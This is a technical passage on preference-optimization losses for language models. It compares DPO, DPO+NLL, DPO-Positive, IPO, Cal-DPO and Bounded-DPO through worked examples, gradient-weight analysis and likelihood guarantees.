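Pang and colleagues tested the term on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They sampled 30 solutions to each training problem from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, then paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. One round of training with the NLL term raised test accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1%. DPO without the term reached 61.8% on the same pairs, and its chosen responses became less likely during training. Running SFT on the chosen responses first did not help, as DPO then reached only 60.3%. SFT alone reached 65.2%, and it made the rejected solutions almost as likely as the chosen ones. In this setting, the full gain required raising the likelihood of the chosen solutions and lowering that of the rejected ones at the same time.

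Pang and colleagues tried four values of α between 0.25 and 2 before settling on 1. They caution that their pairs came mostly from the model itself, so both responses were already fairly likely under it, and that the term may not be necessary for pairs from other sources. A correct solution is also worth imitating, whereas a chosen summary or chat reply may only be the better of two mediocre ones. In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared the losses on summarization and dialogue, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4 as the judge. DPO+NLL had an average win rate of 62.3% on summaries and 60.3% on dialogue, below plain DPO's 64.4% and 64.3%.

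Cho and colleagues argue that α is hard to set. When they map the loss for the running example, the maps for α = 0.01 and 0.1 still resemble DPO's, α = 1 gives the intended behaviour, and α = 10 pulls the policy far from the reference. They argue that any α large enough to correct DPO lets the NLL dominate the update. The NLL also doesn't include the reference policy, so it is lowest when the chosen response has a probability of 1, however unlikely that response was at the start. After 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, their DPO+NLL model had moved almost as far from the reference policy as their DPO model had. So many passes encourage memorisation, so this run is better evidence of the direction of the pull than of its usual size.

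### A guarantee for the SFT term

The opposite view is that the SFT term keeps preference training from going wrong. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive the term from a worst-case argument and call the resulting method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). The abbreviation now often refers to DPO+NLL in general, partly because Pang and colleagues call their method Iterative RPO.

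The argument starts from the fact that a finite set of preference pairs says little about responses unlike those in the data. A reward function can fit every label and still be much too high for such responses, and a policy that maximises it will drift towards them. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the policy π that does best when an adversary chooses the reward function r. The adversary has to fit the labels, but otherwise tries to make π look poor next to a fixed baseline policy. The objective, which π maximises and r minimises, is

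η · [average r under π − average r under the baseline − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + (Bradley–Terry loss of r)

Here η sets how much the adversary cares about making π look poor.

If the maximum and minimum can be swapped, the maximization over the policy is the ordinary RLHF problem, whose optimal value for a prompt x is β log Z(x). DPO's formula gives the reward of a baseline response y as β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Subtracting this reward cancels β log Z(x) and leaves −β log π(y | x) plus a constant. The objective becomes the DPO loss plus ηβ times the NLL of the baseline responses. When the baseline consists of the chosen responses, this is DPO+NLL with α = ηβ. Tuning β in plain DPO could not have the same effect, because β scales the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one equally, while the NLL term changes their ratio.

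The guarantee is that, with N preference pairs, the trained policy's average true reward is at most order 1/√N below that of any comparison policy whose responses the data covers. The data need not cover bad responses well. The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward lies between 0 and some maximum R and belongs to the class of functions under consideration, and that training finds the exact optimum. The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which exceeds 22,000 for R = 5.

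This does not answer the objection about α, because the proof sets both η and β in proportion to 1/√N. α therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the theory supports a term that becomes lighter as the data grows. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005 in their experiments with two models of about 7 billion parameters, which by their formula adds only 1% to the chosen weight at the start of training. The chosen responses stayed notably more likely than under DPO. The gains in quality were small and could be due to chance. On 150 held-out prompts per model, GPT-4 preferred the RPO answers to the DPO answers 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other.

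### DPO-Positive

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed a more selective form of support in *Smaug* (2024). Their loss, DPO-Positive (DPOP), subtracts a penalty from the margin when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy:

L_DPOP = −log σ(β[log ρ_w − log ρ_l − P · max(0, −log ρ_w)])

The penalty factor P is a positive constant, which Cho and colleagues set to 5, following Pal and colleagues. When ρ_w is 1 or more, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When ρ_w is below 1, the chosen log-ratio is multiplied by 1 + P, so the chosen weight becomes 1 + P times the rejected weight. With P = 5, k drops from 1 to 1/6.

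In the entanglement example, k = 1 lowers the chosen response's likelihood and k = 1/6 raises it. Training would therefore keep pushing that likelihood back towards its reference value without raising it much further. Cho and colleagues saw this in a small network with four prompts and four responses to each. Under DPOP, the chosen responses did not become less likely, but their probabilities rose little, and on one prompt the probability hardly changed.

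The penalty also makes a fall in the chosen response's log-likelihood harder to offset. Under DPO, a one-nat fall in the chosen log-likelihood is offset by a one-nat fall in the rejected one, but under DPOP with P = 5, the rejected one must fall by six nats. With the penalty, policy A's loss is 0.766, worse than the starting value of 0.693, while policy B's loss stays at 0.626.

Cho and colleagues object that this penalty is still finite. For any chosen probability above zero, the loss approaches its minimum as the rejected probability goes to zero. If policy A lowered the rejected probability from 0.0001 to below about 0.000006, its loss would again be lower than policy B's, with the chosen probability still at 0.1. With long responses, the rejected probability can easily fall far enough to offset a drop in the chosen one. The rejected responses in Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run lost 26 nats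 on average, enough to offset a fall of more than four nats in the chosen ones.

The objection is correct about where the loss has its minima, but training need not reach a bad one. With k at 1/6, each step pushes the chosen response up much harder than it pushes the rejected one down. In Cho and colleagues' own run on a small Qwen model, the chosen responses became more likely under DPOP. The loss heavily penalizes a large fall in the chosen response's likelihood but does not rule it out.

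### Finite targets in IPO and Cal-DPO

Both of these additions leave DPO's rejected weight in place, and with it the incentive to keep widening the gap. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes that incentive. They were concerned that DPO regularises too weakly and can end in a policy that always gives the same response, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains. Their objective maximises the probability that judges prefer the policy's response to one from a fixed policy, minus a KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the reward in DPO has no upper limit and can overwhelm the penalty. For a dataset of pairs, the loss is

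L_IPO = (log ρ_w − log ρ_l − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target for the difference of log-ratios is 5 nats, so the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's grows by a factor of about 148. The gradient is zero at the target and reverses beyond it. DPO's weights are still three-quarters of their starting value at the target.

IPO limits how far apart training moves the log-probabilities of the two responses, but not how far both can fall. Its two weights are equal, so k is still 1. At β = 0.1, a policy that lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 10 nats and the rejected one's by 15 has a loss of zero. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) also shows that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than IPO's fixed target, a policy with zero loss still ranks the pair wrongly. At the same β, this happens when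 the reference policy makes the rejected response more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one.

Cal-DPO, short for calibrated DPO, gives each response its own target:

L_Cal-DPO = −log σ(log ρ_w − log ρ_l) + (log ρ_w − 1/(2β))² + (log ρ_l + 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the squared terms pull the chosen log-ratio towards +5 and the rejected one towards −5. The loss therefore opposes a fall in both log-ratios, which IPO permits. The two weights are equal at the start. If the chosen response has fallen by 2 nats and the rejected one by 3, the chosen weight is 14.3 and the rejected weight is 4.3, so k is 0.30. The downward push on the rejected response fades out as its log-ratio nears −5. Mouiche and Bahi found that chosen responses still lost a little likelihood under IPO but gained some under Cal-DPO.

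Xiao and colleagues call this calibration because the log-ratios, which act as implicit rewards in DPO, should match the true rewards divided by β. The true rewards can't be determined from preference labels, so they assign +1/2 to every chosen response and −1/2 to every rejected one, however close the two responses are in quality. Matching also omits DPO's log Z(x) term, which can make the target impossible to reach. In the running example, the chosen response can gain at most 0.92 nats, far less than the target of 5. For a response of 200 tokens, 5 nats is only 0.025 nats per token, so the problem mostly affects short or already likely responses.

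### Use in recent training recipes

The NLL term is still common in recipes from 2025 and 2026. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes DPO with β = 0.1 and an NLL coefficient of 0.2, and calls the term crucial for performance. The recipe also excludes the tokens that end a response from the loss, because both responses contain them and the loss would push their probability both up and down. Two recipes for models that judge other models' answers also include the NLL term. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) tried coefficients of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1, while *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) gives the term a small weight to prevent over-optimisation.

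*GroupDPO* (2026) tested four losses that compare groups of responses instead of single pairs. Without the NLL term, the chosen log-ratios fell substantially under all four, and several training runs collapsed after early gains. Adding the term with a coefficient of 1 largely prevented the fall and improved average scores on both models. In the widely used training library TRL, developers can add the term with a single setting, `rpo_alpha`. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows it set to 1, with β = 0.1. Coefficients from different recipes are hard to compare unless the developers state whether they sum the NLL over tokens or average it.

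DPO-Positive is less widely used. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) chose it for an 11-billion-parameter Polish language model because DPO can lower the probability of chosen responses, especially when the two responses differ little. The report also describes an earlier attempt at reinforcement learning with a reward model, which did not improve on DPO. Some newer methods use IPO as a component. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one of its training losses on IPO, citing its bounded preferences. None of these recipes uses Cal-DPO.

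Some developers add no extra loss term for the chosen response. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes the Allen Institute for AI's recipe for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The recipe uses about 378,000 pairs and a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length, with β = 5. For two 200-token responses, this is the same as ordinary DPO with β = 0.025. The division keeps a rejected response from dominating a pair merely because it is longer, but it leaves k at 1 when the responses are equally long.

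## Mixing the policy with the reference policy: Bounded-DPO

DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive both strengthen the push toward the chosen response, but a policy can still lower either loss by making the rejected response ever less likely. *DPO Trainer*, a page in Hugging Face's TRL documentation, notes that in practice DPO typically widens the gap between the two responses by lowering the probability of the rejected one rather than raising that of the chosen one. Bounded-DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose, changes the rejected side of the loss so that making the rejected response less likely still reduces the loss, but only up to a limit.

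### The loss

DPO compares the policy's probability of the chosen response with its probability of the rejected one. Bounded-DPO replaces the latter with a mixture of two probabilities:

π_mix(y_l | x) = λπ_θ(y_l | x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l | x)

The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the policy's share of the mixture. Cho and colleagues recommend 0.5. The chosen response keeps its ordinary probability, so the loss for one pair is

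L_BDPO = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w | x)/π_mix(y_l | x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

Dividing π_mix(y_l | x) by π_ref(y_l | x) gives λρ_l + 1 − λ, which leads to a shorter form:

L_BDPO = −log σ(β[log ρ_w − log(λρ_l + 1 − λ)])

Bounded-DPO differs from DPO only in replacing log ρ_l with log(λρ_l + 1 − λ). Both expressions are zero at the start of training, so Bounded-DPO, like DPO, starts with a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693.

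To sample a response from the mixture, we choose the policy with probability λ or the reference policy with probability 1 − λ, then generate the whole response from the chosen model. π_mix(y_l | x) is the probability that this procedure produces y_l. Even if the policy never generates y_l, the reference policy sometimes does, so the mixture probability cannot drop below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l | x). In the running example, the reference policy gives the rejected response a probability of 0.1, so the floor at λ = 0.5 is 0.05. Training never requires sampling from the mixture, because the loss uses only its probability for y_l.

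### Computing the loss for one pair

Given a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, a training step goes as follows:

1. Run the policy on the prompt with each response, and add up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens to get log π_θ(y_w | x) and log π_θ(y_l | x).
2. Do the same with the reference policy, without tracking gradients.
3. Subtract the reference log-likelihoods from the policy's to get log ρ_w and log ρ_l.
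4. Compute log(λρ_l + 1 − λ) as logaddexp(log λ + log ρ_l, log(1 − λ)).
5. Subtract the result from log ρ_w and multiply by β to get the margin m.
6. Compute the loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), and update the policy by gradient descent.

Step 4 needs some care because the mixture adds probabilities, while everything else in the computation uses their logarithms. The obvious route is to turn the log-likelihoods back into probabilities, add them and take the logarithm. This fails for long responses. A 300-token response at 0.7 per token has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶, which a 32-bit floating-point number rounds to zero. PyTorch's *torch.logaddexp* computes log(e^a + e^b) directly from a and b, and its documentation recommends it for probabilities too small for normal floating-point numbers. The standard trick is to take out the larger of the two:

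log(e^a + e^b) = max(a, b) + log(1 + e^(−|a − b|))

The remaining exponential is never greater than 1, so it cannot overflow, and if it rounds to zero the result is still accurate.

Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of a rejected response from −71 to −74 nats and raised that of the chosen response from −80 to −79, with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. Then log ρ_w = 1 and log ρ_l = −3. The mixture term is log(0.5 × e^(−3) + 0.5) = −0.64, the margin is 0.1 × 1.64 = 0.164, and the loss is 0.614. DPO would count the rejected response's full three-nat drop, giving a margin of 0.4 and a loss of 0.513.

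The mixing has to happen after the token log-probabilities are summed. Mixing the two models token by token would give a different method, with a separate floor under each token. At λ = 0.5, each token could then contribute up to 0.69 nats, so the limit for a 200-token response would be 139 nats, which is high enough that it would rarely have any effect.

Bounded-DPO uses the same four log-likelihoods as DPO, so it needs no additional model or forward pass. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, and three passes over UltraFeedback took 6 hours and 10 minutes with either loss. They published their code, which is built on TRL. Hugging Face lists 15 loss options for the standard DPO trainer, including IPO but not Bounded-DPO, so developers have to supply the loss themselves.

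### How the rejected weight fades

The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to the margin is −σ(−m), as in DPO. A change in the chosen log-likelihood changes the margin by β times as much, so the chosen weight has the same formula as before:

d_w = βσ(−m)

The rejected log-likelihood now reaches the margin through log(λρ_l + 1 − λ), whose slope with respect to log ρ_l is λρ_l/(λρ_l + 1 − λ). The rejected weight therefore has an extra factor:

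d_l = βσ(−m) · λρ_l/(λρ_l + 1 − λ)

Dividing one weight by the other leaves only this factor, which is the weight ratio:

k = λρ_l/(λρ_l + 1 − λ)

At the start of training, ρ_l = 1 and k = λ. As the rejected response becomes less likely, k goes to zero. Automatic differentiation produces k from the loss, so it needs no separate code.

The ratio k is also the probability that the coin toss selected the policy rather than the reference policy, given that the mixture produced y_l. Once the policy has almost stopped producing a rejected response, nearly all of that response's remaining probability under the mixture comes from the reference policy, which training cannot change.

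For λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the table shows how k and the margin respond to the rejected response alone:

| Change in rejected log-likelihood (nats) | ρ_l | k | Added to the Bounded-DPO margin | Added to the DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.30 | 10 | 0.91 | −0.170 | −0.230 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.029 | 0.069 |
| −2.30 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.060 | 0.230 |
| −4.61 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.461 |

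With the mixture, the downward push on a rejected response's probability fades as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference policy. If the response becomes more likely instead, k moves towards 1 and the loss behaves increasingly like DPO.

DPO's rejected weight also shrinks, but at β = 0.1 it halves only after log ρ_w − log ρ_l has grown by 11 nats. At λ = 0.5, k halves from 0.5 to 0.25 once log ρ_l has fallen by 1.1 nats. This is a tenth of the DPO figure because k does not depend on β. Changing β rescales the chosen and rejected weights together, and λ sets the balance between them.

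### The ceiling on the rejected side

Since λρ_l + 1 − λ cannot fall below 1 − λ, the most that the rejected response can ever add to the margin is

β log(1/(1 − λ))

With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, this is 0.069. If the probability of the chosen response doesn't change, even a policy that never produces the rejected response has a loss of about 0.659, compared with 0.693 at the start. Reducing the loss further requires raising the probability of the chosen response. Under DPO, each halving of the rejected response's probability adds another 0.069 to the margin, without limit.

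The ceiling changes the ranking of policies A and B from the running example. Policy A reduced the chosen response's probability from 0.4 to 0.1 and the rejected one's from 0.1 to 0.0001, while policy B moved them to 0.8 and 0.05. With the same settings:

| | DPO loss | Bounded-DPO loss | d_w | d_l | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.50 |
| Policy A | 0.455 | 0.728 | 0.052 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |
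| Policy B | 0.626 | 0.645 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.33 |

The three weight columns are for Bounded-DPO. Policy A had the lowest loss under DPO, but under Bounded-DPO its loss is higher than that of the policy before training. The log-probability of its chosen response has fallen by 1.39 nats, and suppressing the rejected response can offset at most 0.69 nats of that. Lowering the rejected probability from 0.0001 to zero would leave its loss at 0.728. Under DPO-Positive, the same change would again give A a lower loss than B.

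The result depends on λ but not on β. Policy A is worse than the starting policy when λ is below about 0.75, and worse than policy B when λ is below about 0.93. When λ is closer to 1, the ceiling is high enough that A is again better than both.

Bounded-DPO also constrains the level of the two probabilities more than DPO does. Dividing both of policy B's probabilities by ten, to 0.08 and 0.005, leaves its DPO loss unchanged but raises its Bounded-DPO loss from 0.645 to 0.743. The drop in the chosen response's probability raises the Bounded-DPO loss far more than the drop in the rejected response's probability can lower it. Cho and colleagues use the same ceiling to derive a lower limit on the chosen response's probability, assuming that every training step reduces the loss.

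Bounded-DPO has no corresponding ceiling for the chosen response. The reference policy enters the mixture only for the rejected response, so the loss keeps falling as the chosen response becomes more likely, up to a probability of 1. Cho and colleagues present the mixture as a way to keep the trained model near the reference policy, but for the chosen response, the formula ties the model to the reference no more tightly than DPO does.

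### What is unbounded in DPO

Cho and colleagues explain the advantage of mixing through the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability. For the two losses, this slope is

DPO: βσ(−m)/π_θ(y_l | x)

Bounded-DPO: βσ(−m) · λ/π_mix(y_l | x)

where m is the margin of the loss in question. As π_θ(y_l | x) goes to zero with the chosen response held fixed, the DPO slope grows without limit. In the running example it is 0.5 at the start and about 365 at policy A. The Bounded-DPO slope is 0.25 at the start and 0.52 at policy A, because π_mix(y_l | x) cannot fall below 0.05. Cho and colleagues conclude that DPO suffers from unbounded updates and numerical problems as the rejected probability approaches zero, and that Bounded-DPO avoids them.

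DPO does not push harder on a rejected response as that response becomes less likely. As with the slopes that Yan and colleagues examined, the factor 1/π_θ(y_l | x) cancels because training adjusts parameters, not probabilities. This leaves DPO's rejected weight, βσ(−m), which never exceeds β and has fallen from 0.050 at the start to 0.037 at policy A. Ordinary DPO code also never divides by the tiny probability, because it computes the loss from log-likelihoods.

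The bound on the Bounded-DPO slope is also less reassuring for realistic responses than in the example. The slope can be as large as βλ/((1 − λ)π_ref(y_l | x)), which is about 10³⁰ at the usual settings for a 200-token response with a reference probability of 10⁻³¹. If the size of this slope were what made training unstable, a bound this large would not help.

The mixture changes the balance between the chosen and rejected weights, which are always equal in DPO. In Bounded-DPO, the rejected weight starts smaller than the chosen weight and approaches zero as the rejected response becomes unlikely, while the chosen weight remains.

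The chosen weight can even be larger under Bounded-DPO than under DPO. In DPO, a large fall in the rejected response's log-probability raises the margin, which shrinks both weights. In the DPO run of Mouiche and Bahi, which also used β = 0.1, log-probability fell by an average of 11.90 nats for chosen responses and 26.35 for rejected ones. For a pair with exactly those changes, the DPO margin is 1.45 and both weights are 0.019, less than half their initial value. DPO therefore pushes the chosen response up less than it did at the start, even though that response has become much less likely. If Bounded-DPO were applied to the same policy with λ = 0.5, its margin would be −1.12. The chosen weight would be 0.075, about four times DPO's, and the rejected weight would be practically zero.

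Mouiche and Bahi describe a similar effect for their method, Gate-DPO. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the tokens of the rejected response become improbable. The margin then grows more slowly, so the chosen weight also falls more slowly. They call this a delay, because the gate never reaches zero and a large enough fall in the rejected response still brings the chosen weight close to zero. Under Bounded-DPO, with its ceiling of 0.069, the rejected side alone can reduce the chosen weight only from 0.050 to 0.048.

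### The two extremes of λ

At λ = 1, the mixture is the policy itself. Then k is 1, the ceiling is infinite, and Bounded-DPO is DPO. At λ = 0, the mixture is the reference policy, and the loss becomes

−log σ(β log ρ_w)

The loss no longer depends on the rejected response, so the model learns only from the chosen one. SFT does the same but gives every chosen response a constant weight of 1. Here the weight is βσ(−β log ρ_w), which starts at 0.05 for β = 0.1, shrinks slowly as the chosen response becomes more likely and rises towards 0.1 if it becomes less likely. As with SFT, the loss does not prevent the rejected response from becoming more likely along with the chosen one. Cho and colleagues regard both extremes as generally undesirable.

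Between them, the ceiling rises slowly at first and then steeply:

| λ | Initial k | Most that the rejected side can add (nats) | Same, times β = 0.1 | Lowest loss with ρ_w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.011 | 0.688 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.069 | 0.659 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.230 | 0.585 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.461 | 0.489 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99999 | 11.51 | 1.151 | 0.275 |

At λ = 0.9, Bounded-DPO is close to DPO for the first few steps, since k starts at 0.9. But the rejected side can never contribute more than 2.3 nats, whereas rejected responses fell by 26 nats in Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run. Cho and colleagues noticed that their GSM8K result at λ = 0.9 still differed from DPO's and investigated with further tests at 0.999 and 0.99999. The low ceiling at 0.9 offers a simple explanation for the difference.

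### Where suppression stops

If k falls below the disentanglement band, the probability of the rejected response rises along with that of the chosen one. The band ran from 0.3 to 0.83 in the earlier example of gradient entanglement, so we can use the formula for k to find where Bounded-DPO would stop lowering the rejected response's probability in that example. This calculation is an illustration and does not appear in Cho and colleagues' paper or Chen and colleagues'.

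With λ = 0.5, k starts at 0.5, inside the band. The chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. As ρ_l falls, so does k, and it reaches the lower edge of the band when

ρ_l/(1 + ρ_l) = 0.3, which means ρ_l = 3/7 ≈ 0.43

The log-probability of the rejected response has then fallen by about 0.85 nats, which would take a starting probability of 0.1 down to 0.043. At this point, the downward push on the rejected response cancels the upward pull from the chosen response through the shared parameters. If the rejected response fell any further, k would drop below 0.3 and the upward pull would bring it back. It therefore settles near 0.43 times its original probability, while the probability of the chosen response continues to rise.

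Other values of λ move the stopping point:

| λ | Position of the initial k | Rejected log-likelihood settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below the band | +1.35 nats |
| 0.5 | inside | −0.85 nats |
| 0.9 | above | −3.04 nats |
| 0.99 | above | −5.44 nats |

At λ = 0.1, the rejected response ends up almost four times as likely as it was before training. At 0.9 and 0.99, k starts above the band, so the chosen response initially loses likelihood. It begins to recover once the rejected response has lost 0.59 nats at λ = 0.9, or 2.99 nats at λ = 0.99. In this example, a λ near the middle avoids both problems, but the band depends on the pair of gradients.

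The calculation assumes that the gradients stay fixed and that the pair is the only one in the dataset. Neither assumption holds in practice, so the calculation does not predict the exact stopping point for a real model. For example, the chosen response's gradient tends to get shorter as the response becomes more likely, which lowers the band. If the gradient shrank to half its length, the lower edge would move from 0.3 to 0.15, and the rejected response would settle at a loss of 1.73 nats instead of 0.85. More generally, Bounded-DPO has a stopping point whenever the two gradients overlap and the lower edge of the band is below 1, whereas DPO, with k fixed at 1, keeps pushing the rejected response down.

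Mouiche and Bahi derive the same upward pull for Gate-DPO. When the gate is nearly closed, the upward pull from the chosen response can outweigh the remaining downward push on the rejected one. They suggest this is why rejected responses became slightly more likely in some of their runs with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

Stopping so early is reasonable if the rejected response is a decent answer that a judge liked slightly less, because there is little reason to suppress it much further. But if it is an incorrect proof or an unsafe instruction, a fall of 57% leaves the model fairly likely to produce it again.

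### Long responses reach the ceiling quickly

The mixture uses the probability of the whole response, so the drop in log-probability needed to bring the rejected side near its ceiling does not grow with length. At λ = 0.5, a drop of 4.6 nats brings it within 2% of the ceiling and reduces k to 0.01. For a one-token answer, this is a large change, such as a fall in probability from 10% to 0.1%. For a 200-token response, it averages only 0.023 nats per token, which would lower a token's probability from 0.70 to 0.684.

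The model would still be nearly as likely as before to choose each token of such a response, given the preceding ones, yet Bounded-DPO treats the response as almost fully suppressed. In the 100-epoch training runs that Cho and colleagues plot, rejected responses have log-likelihoods several hundred nats below zero, so the whole range over which k changes is about 1% of that distance.

For long responses, k therefore acts almost like a switch. It stays on while the rejected response is at least as likely as under the reference policy and turns off soon after the response becomes less likely. Training on other pairs can easily change a long response's log-probability by a few nats, so a pair's rejected response may lose its influence before the model trains on that pair, or regain it later if other updates make the response more likely.

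Raising λ delays the switch, but only logarithmically. The midpoint, where k = 0.5, comes after the rejected response has lost log(λ/(1 − λ)) nats of log-probability. This is 6.9 nats at λ = 0.999 and 11.5 at 0.99999. To place the midpoint at 20 nats, or 0.1 nats per token for a 200-token response, 1 − λ would have to be about two billionths. k would then stay close to 1 until near the midpoint, so the chosen response would get little protection before it.

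The switch also does not depend on how likely the rejected response was to begin with, because k depends only on the ratio to the reference policy. Ren and Sutherland's account of squeezing suggests that pushing down a response does the most harm when the response is already very unlikely. Bounded-DPO gives such a response the same initial k as any other, and limits the damage by ending the push once the ratio has fallen by a few nats. Gate-DPO's factor depends on the current token probabilities, so it can weaken the push on an unlikely response from the first step. Mouiche and Bahi give a loss that combines the mixture and the gate, but they have not tested it.

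## What the guarantee on chosen-response likelihood covers

Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single preference pair, Bounded-DPO keeps the chosen response's probability to at least a fixed fraction of its value under the reference policy. At λ = 0.5, that fraction is one half. They leave prompts with several pairs to future work. In a dataset with many pairs, a similar limit holds for the average chosen response, but the probabilities of individual responses can fall much further.

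### The policy that minimises the loss

For a single pair, the Bounded-DPO loss falls exactly when this fraction rises:

π_θ(y_w | x) / [λπ_θ(y_l | x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l | x)]

The numerator is at most 1, and the denominator is at least (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l | x), which it reaches when the policy never produces y_l. A policy that always answers with y_w reaches both bounds. So if λ is between 0 and 1 and the reference policy gives y_l some probability, the minimiser gives the chosen response a probability of 1 and the rejected response a probability of 0.

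The same policy minimises the DPO loss, because it makes the chosen response infinitely more likely than the rejected one. But a policy can minimise the DPO loss without minimising the Bounded-DPO loss. Cho and colleagues give the example of a policy with a probability of 0.1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. Its DPO loss is zero, the lowest possible value. In the running example with β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, its Bounded-DPO loss is 0.728, which is higher than both the loss before training (0.693) and the minimum (0.616).

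A softmax never gives any response a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a language model can only approach these minima.

### The lower limit on the chosen probability

The guarantee takes four steps:

1. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so ρ_w = ρ_l = 1 and the margin is 0.
2. If the loss is no higher now than it was at the start, the margin is still at least 0.
3. A margin of at least 0 means that log ρ_w ≥ log(λρ_l + 1 − λ), so ρ_w ≥ 1 − λ + λρ_l.
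4. Since ρ_l cannot be negative, ρ_w ≥ 1 − λ, which means π_θ(y_w | x) ≥ (1 − λ)π_ref(y_w | x).

In stating the result of step 4, Cho and colleagues assume that every training step lowers the loss. A weaker assumption is enough, because the proof uses only the current loss and the starting loss.

Step 3 is stronger than the published result. It rearranges to

1 − ρ_w ≤ λ(1 − ρ_l)

If the rejected response loses some fraction of its probability, the chosen response therefore loses at most λ times that fraction. With λ = 0.5, if the rejected response's probability halves, the chosen response keeps at least 75% of its own, so its probability is at least 0.3 in the running example. If the rejected response becomes more likely, the chosen one must become more likely too.

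The chosen log-likelihood can fall by at most −log(1 − λ) nats, which is 0.69 at λ = 0.5 and 4.6 at λ = 0.99. The actual fall can be much smaller. In the earlier example of gradient entanglement with λ = 0.99, the log-likelihood falls by only about 0.15 nats before it recovers.

The limit does not depend on β or on the response's length. A 200-token response that starts at a log-probability of −71 nats must stay above −71.7. This limit is tight, but it covers only one text, whose initial probability was about 10⁻³¹, so the policy could move nearly all of its probability to a terrible answer and still satisfy the guarantee. Whether other good answers keep their probability depends on how training generalises. Ren and Sutherland found that, under DPO, rephrasings of the chosen response lost probability faster than the response itself.

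### Datasets with many pairs

The proof assumes that training starts at the reference policy. Suppose a developer runs a second round of training but keeps the first round's reference policy. If the rejected response starts the second round ten times as likely as under that reference, then at λ = 0.5 the chosen response can fall to 9% of its probability at the start of the round, instead of 50%.

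A more common problem is that the loss for a given pair can rise, because training updates the model on one batch of pairs at a time, and an update that lowers the loss on that batch may raise it on other pairs. At best, developers can expect the average loss to fall.

The bounds that follow from a lower average loss do not appear in Cho and colleagues' paper, but they are easy to derive. If the average loss over N pairs is no higher than at the start, the total is at most N log 2. No pair has a negative loss, so no single pair can have a loss above that total:

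log(1 + e^(−m)) ≤ N log 2, which means m ≥ −log(2^N − 1)

Inserting the Bounded-DPO margin gives

log ρ_w ≥ log(1 − λ) − log(2^N − 1)/β

For N = 1, the last term is zero and the original guarantee returns. For larger N, the limit quickly becomes too weak to be useful. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5:

| Number of pairs | Largest possible fall for one chosen response (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 11.7 |
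| 10 | 70 |
| 100 | 694 |

With only two pairs, one chosen response can become about 100,000 times less likely. This worst case requires the other pair to have almost no loss, which is possible for long responses. If the model memorises a chosen response whose log-likelihood started at −71 nats, the loss for that pair can drop to 0.0008.

The same argument shows that, in a large dataset, at most half of the chosen responses can lose more than 11.7 nats of log-likelihood, and at most a tenth can lose more than 70.

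The average chosen response has much better protection. The function −log σ(m) is convex, so the average loss is at least as high as the loss at the average margin (Jensen's inequality). An average loss of at most log 2 therefore implies an average margin of at least 0, and

average of log ρ_w ≥ average of log(λρ_l + 1 − λ) ≥ log(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.5, the chosen log-likelihoods can fall by at most 0.69 nats on average, regardless of the number of pairs, as long as the average loss stays at or below its starting value. In Mouiche and Bahi's DPO run, the chosen log-likelihoods fell by 11.90 nats on average while the loss improved. Under Bounded-DPO, a fall that large would push the average loss above its starting value of 0.693, so a developer could detect it. The average loss has to be measured for one policy on one fixed set of pairs, because the loss curve that training software records mixes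 different batches with different stages of the policy. The fixed set can also be held-out pairs.

The theorem about the minimiser cannot hold in general for prompts with more than one pair, which Cho and colleagues leave aside, because two different chosen responses cannot both have a probability of 1. For example, suppose a judge ranks three responses, each with a reference probability of 0.1, and the dataset pairs the best with the middle one and the middle one with the worst. At λ = 0.5, the minimiser gives the best, middle and worst responses probabilities of 0.77, 0.23 and 0, for any β. The middle response keeps some probability because the loss for the pair in which it is chosen would grow without limit as its probability approached 0.

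### How far the minimiser is from the reference policy

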